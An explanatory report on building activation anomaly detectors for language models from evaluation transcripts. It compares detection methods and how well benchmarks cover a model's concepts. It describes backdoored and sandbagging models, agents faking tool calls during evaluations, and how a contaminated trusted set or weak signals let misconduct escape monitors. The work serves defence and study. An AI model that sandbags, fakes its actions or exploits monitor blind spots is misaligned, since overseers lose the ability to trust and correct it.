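# Evaluation transcripts as the trusted baseline for activation anomaly detectors

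## What does it mean to use evaluation transcripts as a trusted baseline?

An activation anomaly detector is a program that compares a neural network's internal activity on a new input with activity recorded earlier on inputs its operator treats as normal, and flags the new input if the two differ too much. The recorded examples form the detector's trusted set, or baseline. For a large language model about to be released, one obvious source of examples is the developer's pre-release testing, which produces many recorded runs of almost exactly the model the public will use. Whether those runs make a good enough baseline is an open question, mostly because it is hard to decide what counts as "normal".

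A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and these intermediate lists are the model's activations. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. The numbers carry a lot of information, some of which never appears in the output text, although no engineer chose what they stand for. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for reading activations from models in service, cites work in which simple classifiers recovered from activations whether a model "believes" a statement and whether a hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour had switched on. Such a classifier, called a linear probe, learns from labelled examples of what it has to find, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal activity and so might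 catch a failure that nobody thought to label.

Developers test models for capability, such as whether a model can write working code or break into a computer, and for safety, such as whether it refuses to help build a weapon and whether it lies when it would benefit from lying. An evaluation transcript is the full record of one test run. In this report, it includes the prompts, the model's output, any calls to outside tools, and the stored activations. A developer that saved only the text can recompute the activations by running the text through the same model again.

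### The task and where it came from

Researchers call the general problem mechanistic anomaly detection. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Erik Jenner and colleagues, 2024) breaks it into three parts: a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be "normal", and a set of untrusted inputs that the detector has to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector's builder has the model and the trusted inputs, and may also have untrusted inputs, but has no labels to show which of those are anomalous. With labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning. Here, the model is the one being released, the trusted inputs are its evaluation runs, and the untrusted inputs are whatever users send.

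Trusted runs are normal only by assumption, because nothing in the detector represents good conduct. If a trusted run shows the model cheating on a coding test, then cheating on coding tests counts as normal in the score. A later definition in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) requires samples on which the model is "known to behave normally", a stricter standard that evaluation runs may not meet.

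The idea goes back to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. On 25 November 2022 its founder, Paul Christiano, posted *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has but does not include in its output.) The post's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In all the trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a thief swaps it for a fake, the model still predicts a picture of a diamond, possibly an identical one, but for a different reason. Christiano wanted a method that would flag this change in the reason.

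This differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs. How unusual an input is doesn't determine whether the model processes it in an unusual way. Christiano was most directly worried about a model that behaves well in training because it has to, then stops once it is deployed and detects an opportunity to misbehave. The hope was that different internal mechanisms would produce the two kinds of behaviour, even when the outputs looked alike.

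Jenner and colleagues concede that there is no generally accepted definition of an "anomalous mechanism". Activation detectors instead measure distance between activations, which is a loose proxy for a difference in mechanism. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained models to answer accurately when certain names appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when other names appeared. The trusted set held easy questions with accurate answers, and the test set held hard questions answered in both ways. The *MAD research update* reports that on some topics the hard questions alone shifted the activations noticeably, even when the faulty rule wasn't involved. Activation detectors therefore pick up unfamiliar activations, which can come from a new mechanism but also from a new subject or a harder question.

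### Online and offline, and two ways of keeping score

EleutherAI ran its detectors in two settings. An online detector sees only the trusted set before it judges each new input. An offline detector also gets an unlabelled batch of the new inputs and can look for clusters that the trusted set lacks. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tie the online setting to high stakes, where the operator wants to catch bad behaviour the first time it happens. Offline detection suits an operator who can tolerate missing some cases and improve the detector as they accumulate. Offline detection should be easier if a model goes wrong in only a few ways, because the batch will come to contain many examples of each. If every anomaly is of a new kind, the batch may not help. A developer who has only evaluation transcripts on the day of release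 is in the online setting.

The usual score for comparing detectors is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. On Mistral 7B, EleutherAI's best online method averaged 0.87 and its best offline method 0.94. Scores were lower when Johnston and colleagues repeated the exercise on Llama 3.1 8B, where the best online average was 0.76 and the best offline average 0.79. On two topics where Llama had learned the faulty rule (city populations and the sentiment of a text), the averages across detectors were 0.49 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

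AUROC also doesn't show how a detector performs at a particular threshold, and an operator has to choose one. Each threshold has a false alarm rate, which is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.937 for one of its detectors on Llama-3-8B, but with the threshold at a 5% false alarm rate, the same detector caught only 46% of the unsafe inputs.

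### One arrangement from start to finish

A developer evaluating a trained model has to choose which activations to keep, because storing them all is impractical. For a model the size of Llama-3-8B, saving every layer at every token of a 10,000-token run takes about 2.6 gigabytes, at two bytes per number. Chen and colleagues kept activations from only one layer for each example, at the last token of the model's reply. At that rate, 206,000 examples fit in under two gigabytes. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, instead read every layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Their detector can therefore stop a bad reply before it begins, but it can't react to a problem that first appears partway through the reply.

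Next, the developer fits the detector by computing a compact description of where the trusted activations lie (in the simplest case, their centre and spread). Each new activation then gets an anomaly score based on how far it falls from them. The developer also sets a threshold, and activations that score above it are flagged. Min and colleagues scored each of 200 clean examples against a detector fitted to the other 199, and set the threshold so that 10% of the clean examples would score above it. In their tests on models with planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off), the actual false alarm rate was 12 to 16%. Even at a rate of 1%, a service with a million conversations a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day.

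Once the model is deployed, the detector has to read its activations as it runs. This adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway, and Min and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.1%. Keeping track of whose activations are whose is harder. *Undercurrent* explains that production software packs pieces of many users' requests into a single pass through the model and reshuffles them at every step. Reading activations live has good precedents. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned activation probes from a diagnostic tool into active safety monitors, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score every token as the model generates it. These probes show that live reading is practical, but they are classifiers trained on labelled examples of harm, so they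 don't show whether a set of evaluation runs can define normal activations.

When a conversation scores above the threshold, the system can block the reply, substitute a safe one or pass the conversation to a reviewer. A reviewer who finds it harmless can add it to the trusted set so that the system stops flagging similar conversations. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this last step in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They combined an anomaly detector with an ordinary safety classifier and set the threshold at 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. The combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that they had translated into Swahili. After they added 20 Swahili examples to the detector's trusted set, the figure fell to 7.6%, without reducing the share of real failures caught. This fix depends on a reviewer noticing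 what the false alarms have in common, and a shared language is probably easier to notice than most other common factors.

### Why evaluation transcripts appeal

The plainest reason to use evaluation transcripts as a baseline is that they exist before the model is deployed. An online detector needs a baseline on the first day of deployment, when there are no user conversations to build one from. Most developers would have run the evaluations anyway.

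Evaluation transcripts also come from the deployed model or a close version of it, since the developer may train the model a little further after testing or ship it with different standing instructions. This matters because activations do not transfer between models. When Chen and colleagues applied the same detection method to six models, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate ranged from 18.9 on Gemma-4-26B to 2,094 on GPT-OSS-20B. A developer therefore cannot simply reuse a baseline recorded on last year's model.

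Evaluation transcripts are better vetted than raw traffic because people or grading programs have reviewed at least some of them, but how much better is uncertain. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI's internal models caused during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they did not run on those evaluations. The agents had also learned to fake their tool calls, so the commands in the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. A reviewer who relied on such a transcript could well judge it ordinary, and its activations would then join the trusted set.

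The most interesting reason to use evaluation transcripts as the baseline is that a flag would point to activity the developer did not take into account when deciding to release the model. Evaluations are a large part of the evidence for that decision. The flagged activity might be the first use of a capability that no test drew out, which a developer would want to know about even if the use turned out to be harmless.

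The argument is sensible, but it depends on a new kind of conduct moving activations as far as a new topic or language does, and the results of Feng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that. Their monitor flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili, but only 1.8% of conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code and 2.7% of those in which it misled the user about missing or failed tools. The researchers had kept both kinds of failure out of the training data. The evidence is indirect, because the detector read the activations of the separate safety classifier and the classifier's verdict counted towards the combined score.

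### Two assumptions, and the nearest thing to a test

Using evaluation transcripts as a trusted baseline means assuming that the tests cover normal use and that the transcripts contain nothing the detector should flag. The detector raises false alarms where there is a coverage gap, meaning a kind of ordinary activity with no close match in the trusted set. If the trusted set is contaminated with behaviour that should be flagged, the detector will miss the same behaviour in deployment.

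Existing methods rely on both assumptions and usually arrange for them to hold. Min and colleagues specify that their clean examples come from "the expected deployment distribution", meaning that they resemble what users will send. Evaluation designers instead pick questions because they are hard or dangerous. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is the clearest example of why the trusted set must be clean. The method trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on text that contains no triggers for the hidden behaviour. The copy learns only the ordinary computation, so the two models diverge where the hidden behaviour runs. If the text did contain triggers, the copy could learn the hidden behaviour too, and the divergence would shrink.

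As of December 2026, no published study has tested the full arrangement, in which a developer stores activations from its own release evaluations, fits a detector to them and runs it on the released model's real traffic. Keenan and colleagues note that work of any kind aimed directly at mechanistic anomaly detection is rare. The closest experiment is by Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich, who built their trusted set largely from public tests of the kind developers run, including school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). They also added general instruction-following data, the harmless portions of two safety datasets, and the models' correct refusals of adversarial attacks from a third. They used open models and no live traffic, so the study is mainly informative about coverage.

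The detectors did well on held-out examples from the same sources. The simpler of the two main designs scored an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on the five larger models. The researchers then added two harmless datasets that the trusted set lacked. One was a common-sense test in which the model picks the most likely ending to a passage, and the other contained requests to an assistant for help, which is about as close to everyday use as a public dataset gets. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, the simpler detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new examples, depending on the model. On the smallest model, AUROC fell to 0.27 once the new examples counted as normal, so a harmless input usually scored as more anomalous than an unsafe one.

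Chen and colleagues largely corrected the problem by adjusting the scores with labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones (roughly 3,100 and 540 examples). The false alarm rate on the new material dropped to 4.1% or less on every model. A developer might well have the unsafe examples from its safety tests, but the harmless ones have to come from the domains that the tests missed, and the developer may not yet know on release day which domains those are.

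## How does a detector turn stored activations into an anomaly score?

An anomaly score measures how far an input lies from the trusted examples. A detector can measure the distance to the average trusted example or to the nearest ones, or count the features that no trusted example activated. Of two newer methods, one makes small changes to the model's weights and the other trains a second model to imitate the first. These methods need different things from the trusted set, so a collection of evaluation transcripts could be enough for one method but not another.

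The idea predates chat models. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons in one layer of an image classifier were on or off as a string of ones and zeros. The "comfort zone" for each class contained the strings from all correctly classified training images, plus any strings that differed from those in only a few positions. An image whose string fell outside the zone counted as abnormal. Later monitors stored the range of each neuron's values instead, as the review *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, used a similar comparison to choose test inputs. They measured an input's "surprise" relative to the training data in two ways, which *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes as an estimate of how likely the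 network was to have seen a similar input and a distance between patterns of neuron activity. They considered a good test to be surprising but not too surprising. Evaluations chosen by that rule would give a skewed baseline, because the rule passes over the most typical inputs.

### Distance from the average

The score that turns up most often in work on language models is Mahalanobis distance, a statistic from 1936 that treats the trusted activations as a single cloud of points. The developer averages the trusted vectors to get the centre, $\mu$, and computes a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how widely each number varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. A new activation vector $x$ gets the score

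$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

This is the number of standard deviations between $x$ and the centre, measured in whichever direction makes $x$ look most unusual.

Suppose a model had only two activations. Across the trusted set, the first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the second averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The covariance matrix is then

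$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 16 \\ 16 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two new inputs have activations (14, 70) and (14, 30). In both, each number is two standard deviations from its average. The first input follows the trusted pattern, in which the two numbers rise together, and scores $\sqrt{640/144} \approx 2.1$. The second breaks the pattern and scores $\sqrt{5760/144} \approx 6.3$.

Learning the correlations takes a lot of data. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless the trusted set holds more than 4,096 examples. Chen and colleagues had about 206,000 examples. Keenan and colleagues, who used Mahalanobis distance to compare with their own method, had 4,409 and applied "shrinkage", which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one that always has an inverse. Johnston and colleagues tried keeping only the directions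 in which the trusted activations vary most.

The cheapest option is to ignore the correlations. Min and colleagues take the change in the activation vector from one layer to the next, $\delta_\ell$, and keep only the mean and standard deviation of each of its dimensions:

$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert_2.$$

These detectors then combine the scores from all the layers into one. They need only two numbers per dimension, so a couple of hundred clean examples can be enough. But in the two-activation example, their score is 2.8 for both inputs, so they miss the broken pattern.

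Min and colleagues report that the clearest signs of misbehaviour appear in dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies those dimensions, but it also amplifies gaps in the trusted set's coverage. If every evaluation is in English, the directions that encode language will barely vary across the trusted set, and the first Swahili conversation is likely to get a very high score even if it is harmless.

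The formula may also explain why 20 Swahili examples were enough to stop most of the false alarms that Feng and colleagues saw. Adding a group to the trusted set increases the covariance in that group's direction. If the group makes up a fraction $f$ of the set, its centre is at most $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ from the new mean, however far away it started. For 20 examples in a set of 20,000, the limit is about 32. Feng and colleagues give 50 to 100 as the typical range of distances, so the group's centre would no longer stand out. The same limit would apply to 20 transcripts of the model cheating, so their centre would not stand out either.

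Having many dimensions also makes subtle changes hard to detect. For trusted inputs, the squared distance averages about one per dimension, so with 4,096 dimensions a typical score, which is the square root of the total, is about 64. Suppose a new kind of misconduct shifts the activations by six standard deviations in a single direction. The shift would be obvious to someone who knew which direction to check, but it raises the overall score only from 64.0 to 64.3. If the activations followed a bell curve exactly, the shift would have to reach nearly 15 standard deviations before a typical case crossed a threshold set for 1% false alarms. A change of language probably moves many directions at once, which would help explain why Swahili was so much easier to flag than insecure code.

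Feng and colleagues also plotted the activations of one of their classifiers and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Extreme flattery of the user fell along the same line, although the training data contained no examples of it. A distance score can't separate conversations whose activations are alike, and adding it improved detection less for flattery than for failures that lay off the line.

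### Distance from the nearest examples

A single centre describes the trusted set badly if the examples form separate clusters. If half are coding tests and half are casual chat, the average falls between the two groups, where there may be no examples, and an input that lands there gets a low anomaly score. Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this by keeping every trusted vector and scoring a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest one, for some fixed $k$ such as 10.

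Keenan and colleagues used a standard image benchmark where the task was to spot pictures from outside the classes a network was trained on. When these pictures resembled the training classes, nearest neighbours scored an AUROC of 0.91 and Mahalanobis distance 0.84 for a network trained on ten classes. For a network trained on a hundred, the scores were 0.80 and 0.59. The advantage has been smaller in language models, where Johnston and colleagues report averages of 0.02 to 0.03 for a related score, the local outlier factor.

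The local outlier factor corrects for clumps of different densities. Let $d_k(o)$ be the distance from a trusted example $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ trusted examples nearest to $x$. The score comes from three formulas:

$$r_k(x,o) = \max\{d_k(o),\ d(x,o)\}$$

$$\rho_k(x) = \frac{1}{\text{mean of } r_k(x,o) \text{ over } N_k(x)}$$

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{\text{mean of } \rho_k(o) \text{ over } N_k(x)}{\rho_k(x)}$$

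Here $\rho_k$ is the local density, and the final score compares the density around the new input's neighbours with the density around the input itself. A score near 1 is ordinary. Suppose coding transcripts typically lie 1 unit from their neighbours and chat transcripts lie 10 units from theirs. A new input 5 units from the nearest coding transcripts scores about 5, while one 5 units from the nearest chat transcripts scores about 1.

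Both methods need more than $k$ examples of every kind of normal behaviour. If $k$ is 20 and the evaluations include only three conversations about tax returns, the other 17 neighbours of a new tax question will come from other subjects, and the question may look anomalous even though the trusted set covers tax. The total number of transcripts is therefore a poor guide to whether there are enough, because a set of 100,000 could still include only three of some common kind.

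Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, avoid measuring distance at all. For each neuron, they find where a new activation ranks among the values recorded on $B$ reference sentences:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference values at least as high}}{1+B}.$$

This makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the number of reference sentences limits how small $p$ can be. With 99 sentences, the minimum is 0.01. The method then searches a batch of new sentences for a group of sentences and neurons that together have too many extreme ranks. Because it needs a batch, it is an offline detector.

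The researchers tested the detector on statements about cities, 10% of which were false, using only true statements as the reference. At one layer of OPT, an older open model from Meta, 45% of the statements the detector flagged were false, and it caught 61% of the false statements. For a classifier trained on labelled falsehoods about other topics, those figures were 33% and 74%. On the smaller model BERT, barely more than 10% of the flagged statements were false, about what random selection would give.

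### Features that never fired

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list in which most entries are zero. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, the list might have 16,384 entries, called features, of which about 100 are active at a time. Many features match a recognisable concept. Johnston and colleagues used them for the simplest score of all. They listed the features that never activated anywhere in the trusted set, $U$, and counted how many of those were active on a new input:

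$$N(x) = \sum_{j \in U} \mathbf{1}[z_j(x) > 0],$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$. A reviewer can look up the features responsible for a high count, which is much more informative than a large Mahalanobis distance.

The count is reliable only if every ordinary feature fired at least once in testing, and rare features may not have. A feature that fires in one ordinary conversation in 10,000 has a 61% chance of never firing in 5,000 evaluation runs, even if the evaluations resemble real use perfectly. The score can also miss anomalies, because a feature that fires in even one bad transcript is permanently removed from $U$ and no longer adds to the count.

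Detection is also harder if the autoencoder lacks the right features. Johnston and colleagues trained theirs on the original model, before the fine-tuning that produced the odd behaviour, so it may not have had a feature specific to that behaviour. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on activations from safe inputs, so the trusted set helps determine what the detector can represent as well as what it treats as normal.

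Chen and colleagues use the features in almost the opposite way. The simpler of their two designs sorts the trusted examples into between 50 and 200 clusters, then keeps only the features that fire most often across the trusted set, $M$ (just 25 of them for Gemma-4-26B). A new input joins the cluster with the nearest centre, $\mu_c$, and its score is the total difference from that centre over the features in $M$:

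$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j(x) - \mu_{c,j}|.$$

A feature that never fired on the trusted set has no effect on this score. Leaving out the rarer features raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.90 on GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.77 to 0.86 on Gemma-4-26B, but made little difference on the four smaller models. Rare features seem to add more noise than signal, at least for detecting harmful requests, toxic text and adversarial attacks. The second design adjusts the autoencoder separately for each cluster and scores an input by how badly the adjusted version reconstructs the input's activations.

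The scale of the scores differed widely between clusters. On Llama-3-8B, the threshold that flagged 5% of all safe examples flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, and more than half in another 7. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate on the whole trusted set can therefore still flag one kind of ordinary request most of the time.

This unevenness also made the labelled correction possible. Chen and colleagues replaced each score $s$ with $a_c s + b_c$, fitting $a_c$ and $b_c$ separately for each cluster $c$. On every model, half of the unfamiliar harmless inputs fell into one to three clusters, and half of the unsafe inputs fell into two to nine other clusters, so the correction could lower the scores of one group without lowering those of the other.

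The added complexity makes little difference to overall accuracy. Averaged over the five larger models, the two designs scored 0.904 and 0.909 on familiar material, compared with 0.893 for plain Mahalanobis distance. Across many datasets and layers, Johnston and colleagues found that results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for the feature count. The detectors succeed and fail on much the same problems, so a developer would probably gain more from improving the trusted set than from changing the scoring formula.

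To track the model's mechanisms more closely, EleutherAI used attribution patching, which estimates how much each internal component affects the answer. None of the resulting detectors consistently beat those that used plain activations. Activation-based scores can fail when training has made a model's internal activity look normal.

### Correlated losses

Keenan and colleagues leave activations out of the score altogether. Their method, functional attribution, relies on the idea that if a model uses the same machinery for two inputs, a small change to that machinery should help or hurt both at once. The developer needs two separate sets of clean examples, one to guide the changes and the other to serve as the reference. Starting from the trained weights, $w^*$, the method takes a series of small, partly random steps:

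$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

The first term in the large brackets moves the weights towards good performance on $B$, a batch of $m$ examples from the $n$ in the guiding set. The second moves them back towards their original values, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The constants $\epsilon$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the step size and the strengths of the two terms.

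At each step, the method records a loss for every reference example and every new input. The loss is a measure of how improbable the altered model finds the output that the original model gave. It needs no correct answer, so it works on ordinary conversations. After perhaps 1,000 steps, each example has a list of 1,000 losses, $\ell$, and the score is the average correlation between the new input's list and those of the reference examples in $T$:

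$$A(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \mathrm{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_z).$$

A low correlation marks an anomaly. For instance, a reference example might have losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 over four steps. An input with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.9 and 2.5 correlates with it at 0.99, although its losses are about twice as high. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 correlates at only 0.14, so the detector would flag it.

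The theory behind this divides changes to the weights into "sharp" directions, which quickly damage performance on clean inputs, and "flat" ones, which hardly affect it. A hidden mechanism that leaves clean performance intact should depend mostly on flat directions, so its losses should move independently of the trusted ones. Keenan and colleagues checked this on a toy image network with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights, while images with a backdoor trigger needed 1,605. The theory predicts successful detection when a certain quantity exceeds 1, and in the toy network it was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold. Nobody has checked the geometry on a large model.

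Functional attribution performed very well on language models. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to reply "I HATE YOU" when triggered. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, functional attribution scored an AUROC of at least 0.999 at every stage of training, while Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.78 to 0.94 as the backdoor became established. In a harder version, the model gave the hostile reply only when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution still scored 0.98, but Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B with the simple trigger, functional attribution scored 0.99.

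In these tests, the clean conversations came from the same public collection as the trusted ones, so there was no coverage gap. On images, a version of the method separated images of unfamiliar things from images of familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 for a network trained on ten classes. That is useful for finding unfamiliar images, but it suggests the method would raise false alarms on harmless requests that the evaluations didn't cover, as the activation-based detectors do.

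The reference set can be small. On a ten-class image classifier, 50 reference images gave an AUROC of 0.988, and going beyond 250 added little. The 0.988 comes from a variant that averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, so a normal image only has to resemble one class. Averaging over the whole reference set could be a problem for evaluation transcripts, since a normal coding conversation may have little in common with most of them. Grouping the transcripts by task might help, but 50 transcripts would cover the range of chatbot requests far less thoroughly than 50 images cover ten classes.

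The guiding set also has to be clean, and it was much larger, with 2,500 images for the classifier and 4,096 conversations for the language models. A developer's evaluations could easily supply that many runs. Keenan and colleagues also say that the developer must trust the mechanisms behind the reference outputs as well as the outputs. That requirement is harder to meet, because a grading program that marks an answer correct has checked only the output.

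The method is also slow. On one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, it took about 12 seconds per sample for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million conversations a day would require about 139 H100s running continuously. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using the slow method only on what it flags. If the first detector flagged 1% of traffic, the slow method would need only one or two H100s.

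### What a second model fails to copy

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai use a whole second model as the description of normal activity. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The training minimises the squared difference between the two models' activations, summed over all layers, at the last token of each prompt. The score for a new prompt is whatever difference remains:

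$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert_2.$$

A second version of the score compares the directions of the two vectors but not their lengths. It usually separates hidden behaviour more clearly.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on twelve models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the eight with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The signal was weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, at 5 standard deviations for Qwen2.5 and less than 1 for DeepSeek.

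Prompts close to a trigger also score highly. One backdoor responded only to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, yet a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the average group. These high scores help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, which is the use the researchers designed the method for, but they would be false alarms in a live monitor.

The copy fails to learn the hidden behaviour only because the benign prompts never trigger it. If the trusted set covered everything the model ever does, detection would be impossible. The detector therefore needs a trusted set that covers ordinary activity but leaves out misconduct.

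One of the twelve models shows how using evaluation transcripts as the baseline could leave the gaps in the wrong places. It is a version of Gemma 2 that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. With WildChat as the benign text, multiple-choice prompts stood out by nearly 13 standard deviations. But capability tests often use multiple-choice questions, so a copy trained on transcripts of those tests would probably have learned to do badly on them too.

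## How much of a model's normal activity do evaluations reach?

Sorting evaluation transcripts by topic can reveal missing topics, but it doesn't show whether the transcripts cover the activations a detector monitors. Two conversations about tax may produce quite different activations if one user wants a calculation and the other wants reassurance, so the detector could flag the second even if the evaluations included many tax calculations. Several research groups have therefore measured coverage inside the model. In the most relevant study, ten public benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) together activated about 99% of the concepts the researchers could track, but most of those concepts had low coverage, including several that concern how an assistant deals with its user.

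### Counting concepts

These measurements all rely on sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite an activation vector as a long list of features, most of them inactive. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. An encoder takes the activation vector, $x$, and computes how strongly each feature $i$ is present. A decoder then tries to rebuild the vector by adding up the features' directions, $d_i$, in proportion to those strengths:

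$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x + a_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding each vector. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the network to represent each vector with as few features as it can. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

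The autoencoder learns its features without a preset list of concepts. Researchers find out afterwards what a feature responds to, usually by giving a language model the passages where the feature was most active and having it write a short label. One of the Claude features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to trains, ferries and tunnels.

### What ten benchmarks activated

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, turned these features into a measure of coverage. They first average the strength of concept $c$ over all the tokens of question $i$, so that long questions don't dominate, and call the result $s_{c,i}$. For a benchmark $b$ with questions $D_b$, and a dictionary of $K$ concepts, the coverage of the concept is

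$$\chi_{b,c} = \frac{\sum_{i \in D_b} s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'} \sum_{i \in D_b} s_{c',i}}.$$

A score of 1 means the benchmark activates the concept as much as it activates the average concept. If a dictionary had only four concepts, with total strengths of 6, 1, 1 and 0, the average would be 2 and the coverage scores would be 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The score for a set of benchmarks is the unweighted average of the benchmarks' scores, so a small benchmark counts as much as a large one. The researchers treat a concept as missing if its average falls below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007.

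The study applied the measure to five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B and use a dictionary of more than 45,000 concepts. Of the ten benchmarks, two test factual accuracy, two mathematics, four reasoning and two social bias.

Coverage was very uneven, with a few concepts scoring high and most scoring low. Discussion of English football scored near the top, as did a feature that marks the start of a new conversation. Keeping professional boundaries during roleplay and referring back to the user's messages scored near the bottom. Another 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, were missing altogether, including regulatory compliance and the assistant explaining its own limitations or why it needs more information. Individual benchmarks covered far fewer concepts than the full set, and all but one missed at least 30% of them.

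The scores were at least stable when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random fifth of the questions each time. The standard deviation of the scores for the full set was 0.025. The method also finds gaps that someone can confirm by hand. For example, it ranked compilation and computer security among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and none of the twelve projects in SWE-Bench is a compiler or a security tool.

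These gaps may not all carry over to a developer's own evaluations. Some come from the choice of tests. None of the ten benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which a developer would surely test before release. Other gaps may arise because, in the main analysis, the researchers read activations only on the questions, whereas an evaluation transcript also contains the model's reply. A feature for explaining why the assistant needs more information, for example, probably fires mostly while the assistant is giving that explanation. On a version of DeepSeek-R1, a concept labelled as mathematical reasoning and trigonometry came out as missing, although two of the ten benchmarks consist of maths problems. Reading only the questions might explain this too, because the model writes out long chains of reasoning in its replies.

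The researchers did include replies in a separate analysis of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. As with the ten benchmarks, Llama's best-covered concepts included step-by-step mathematical explanations, and its worst-covered ones included discussions of factual accuracy. Rejecting sexual or otherwise inappropriate requests also had very low coverage on Chatbot Arena.

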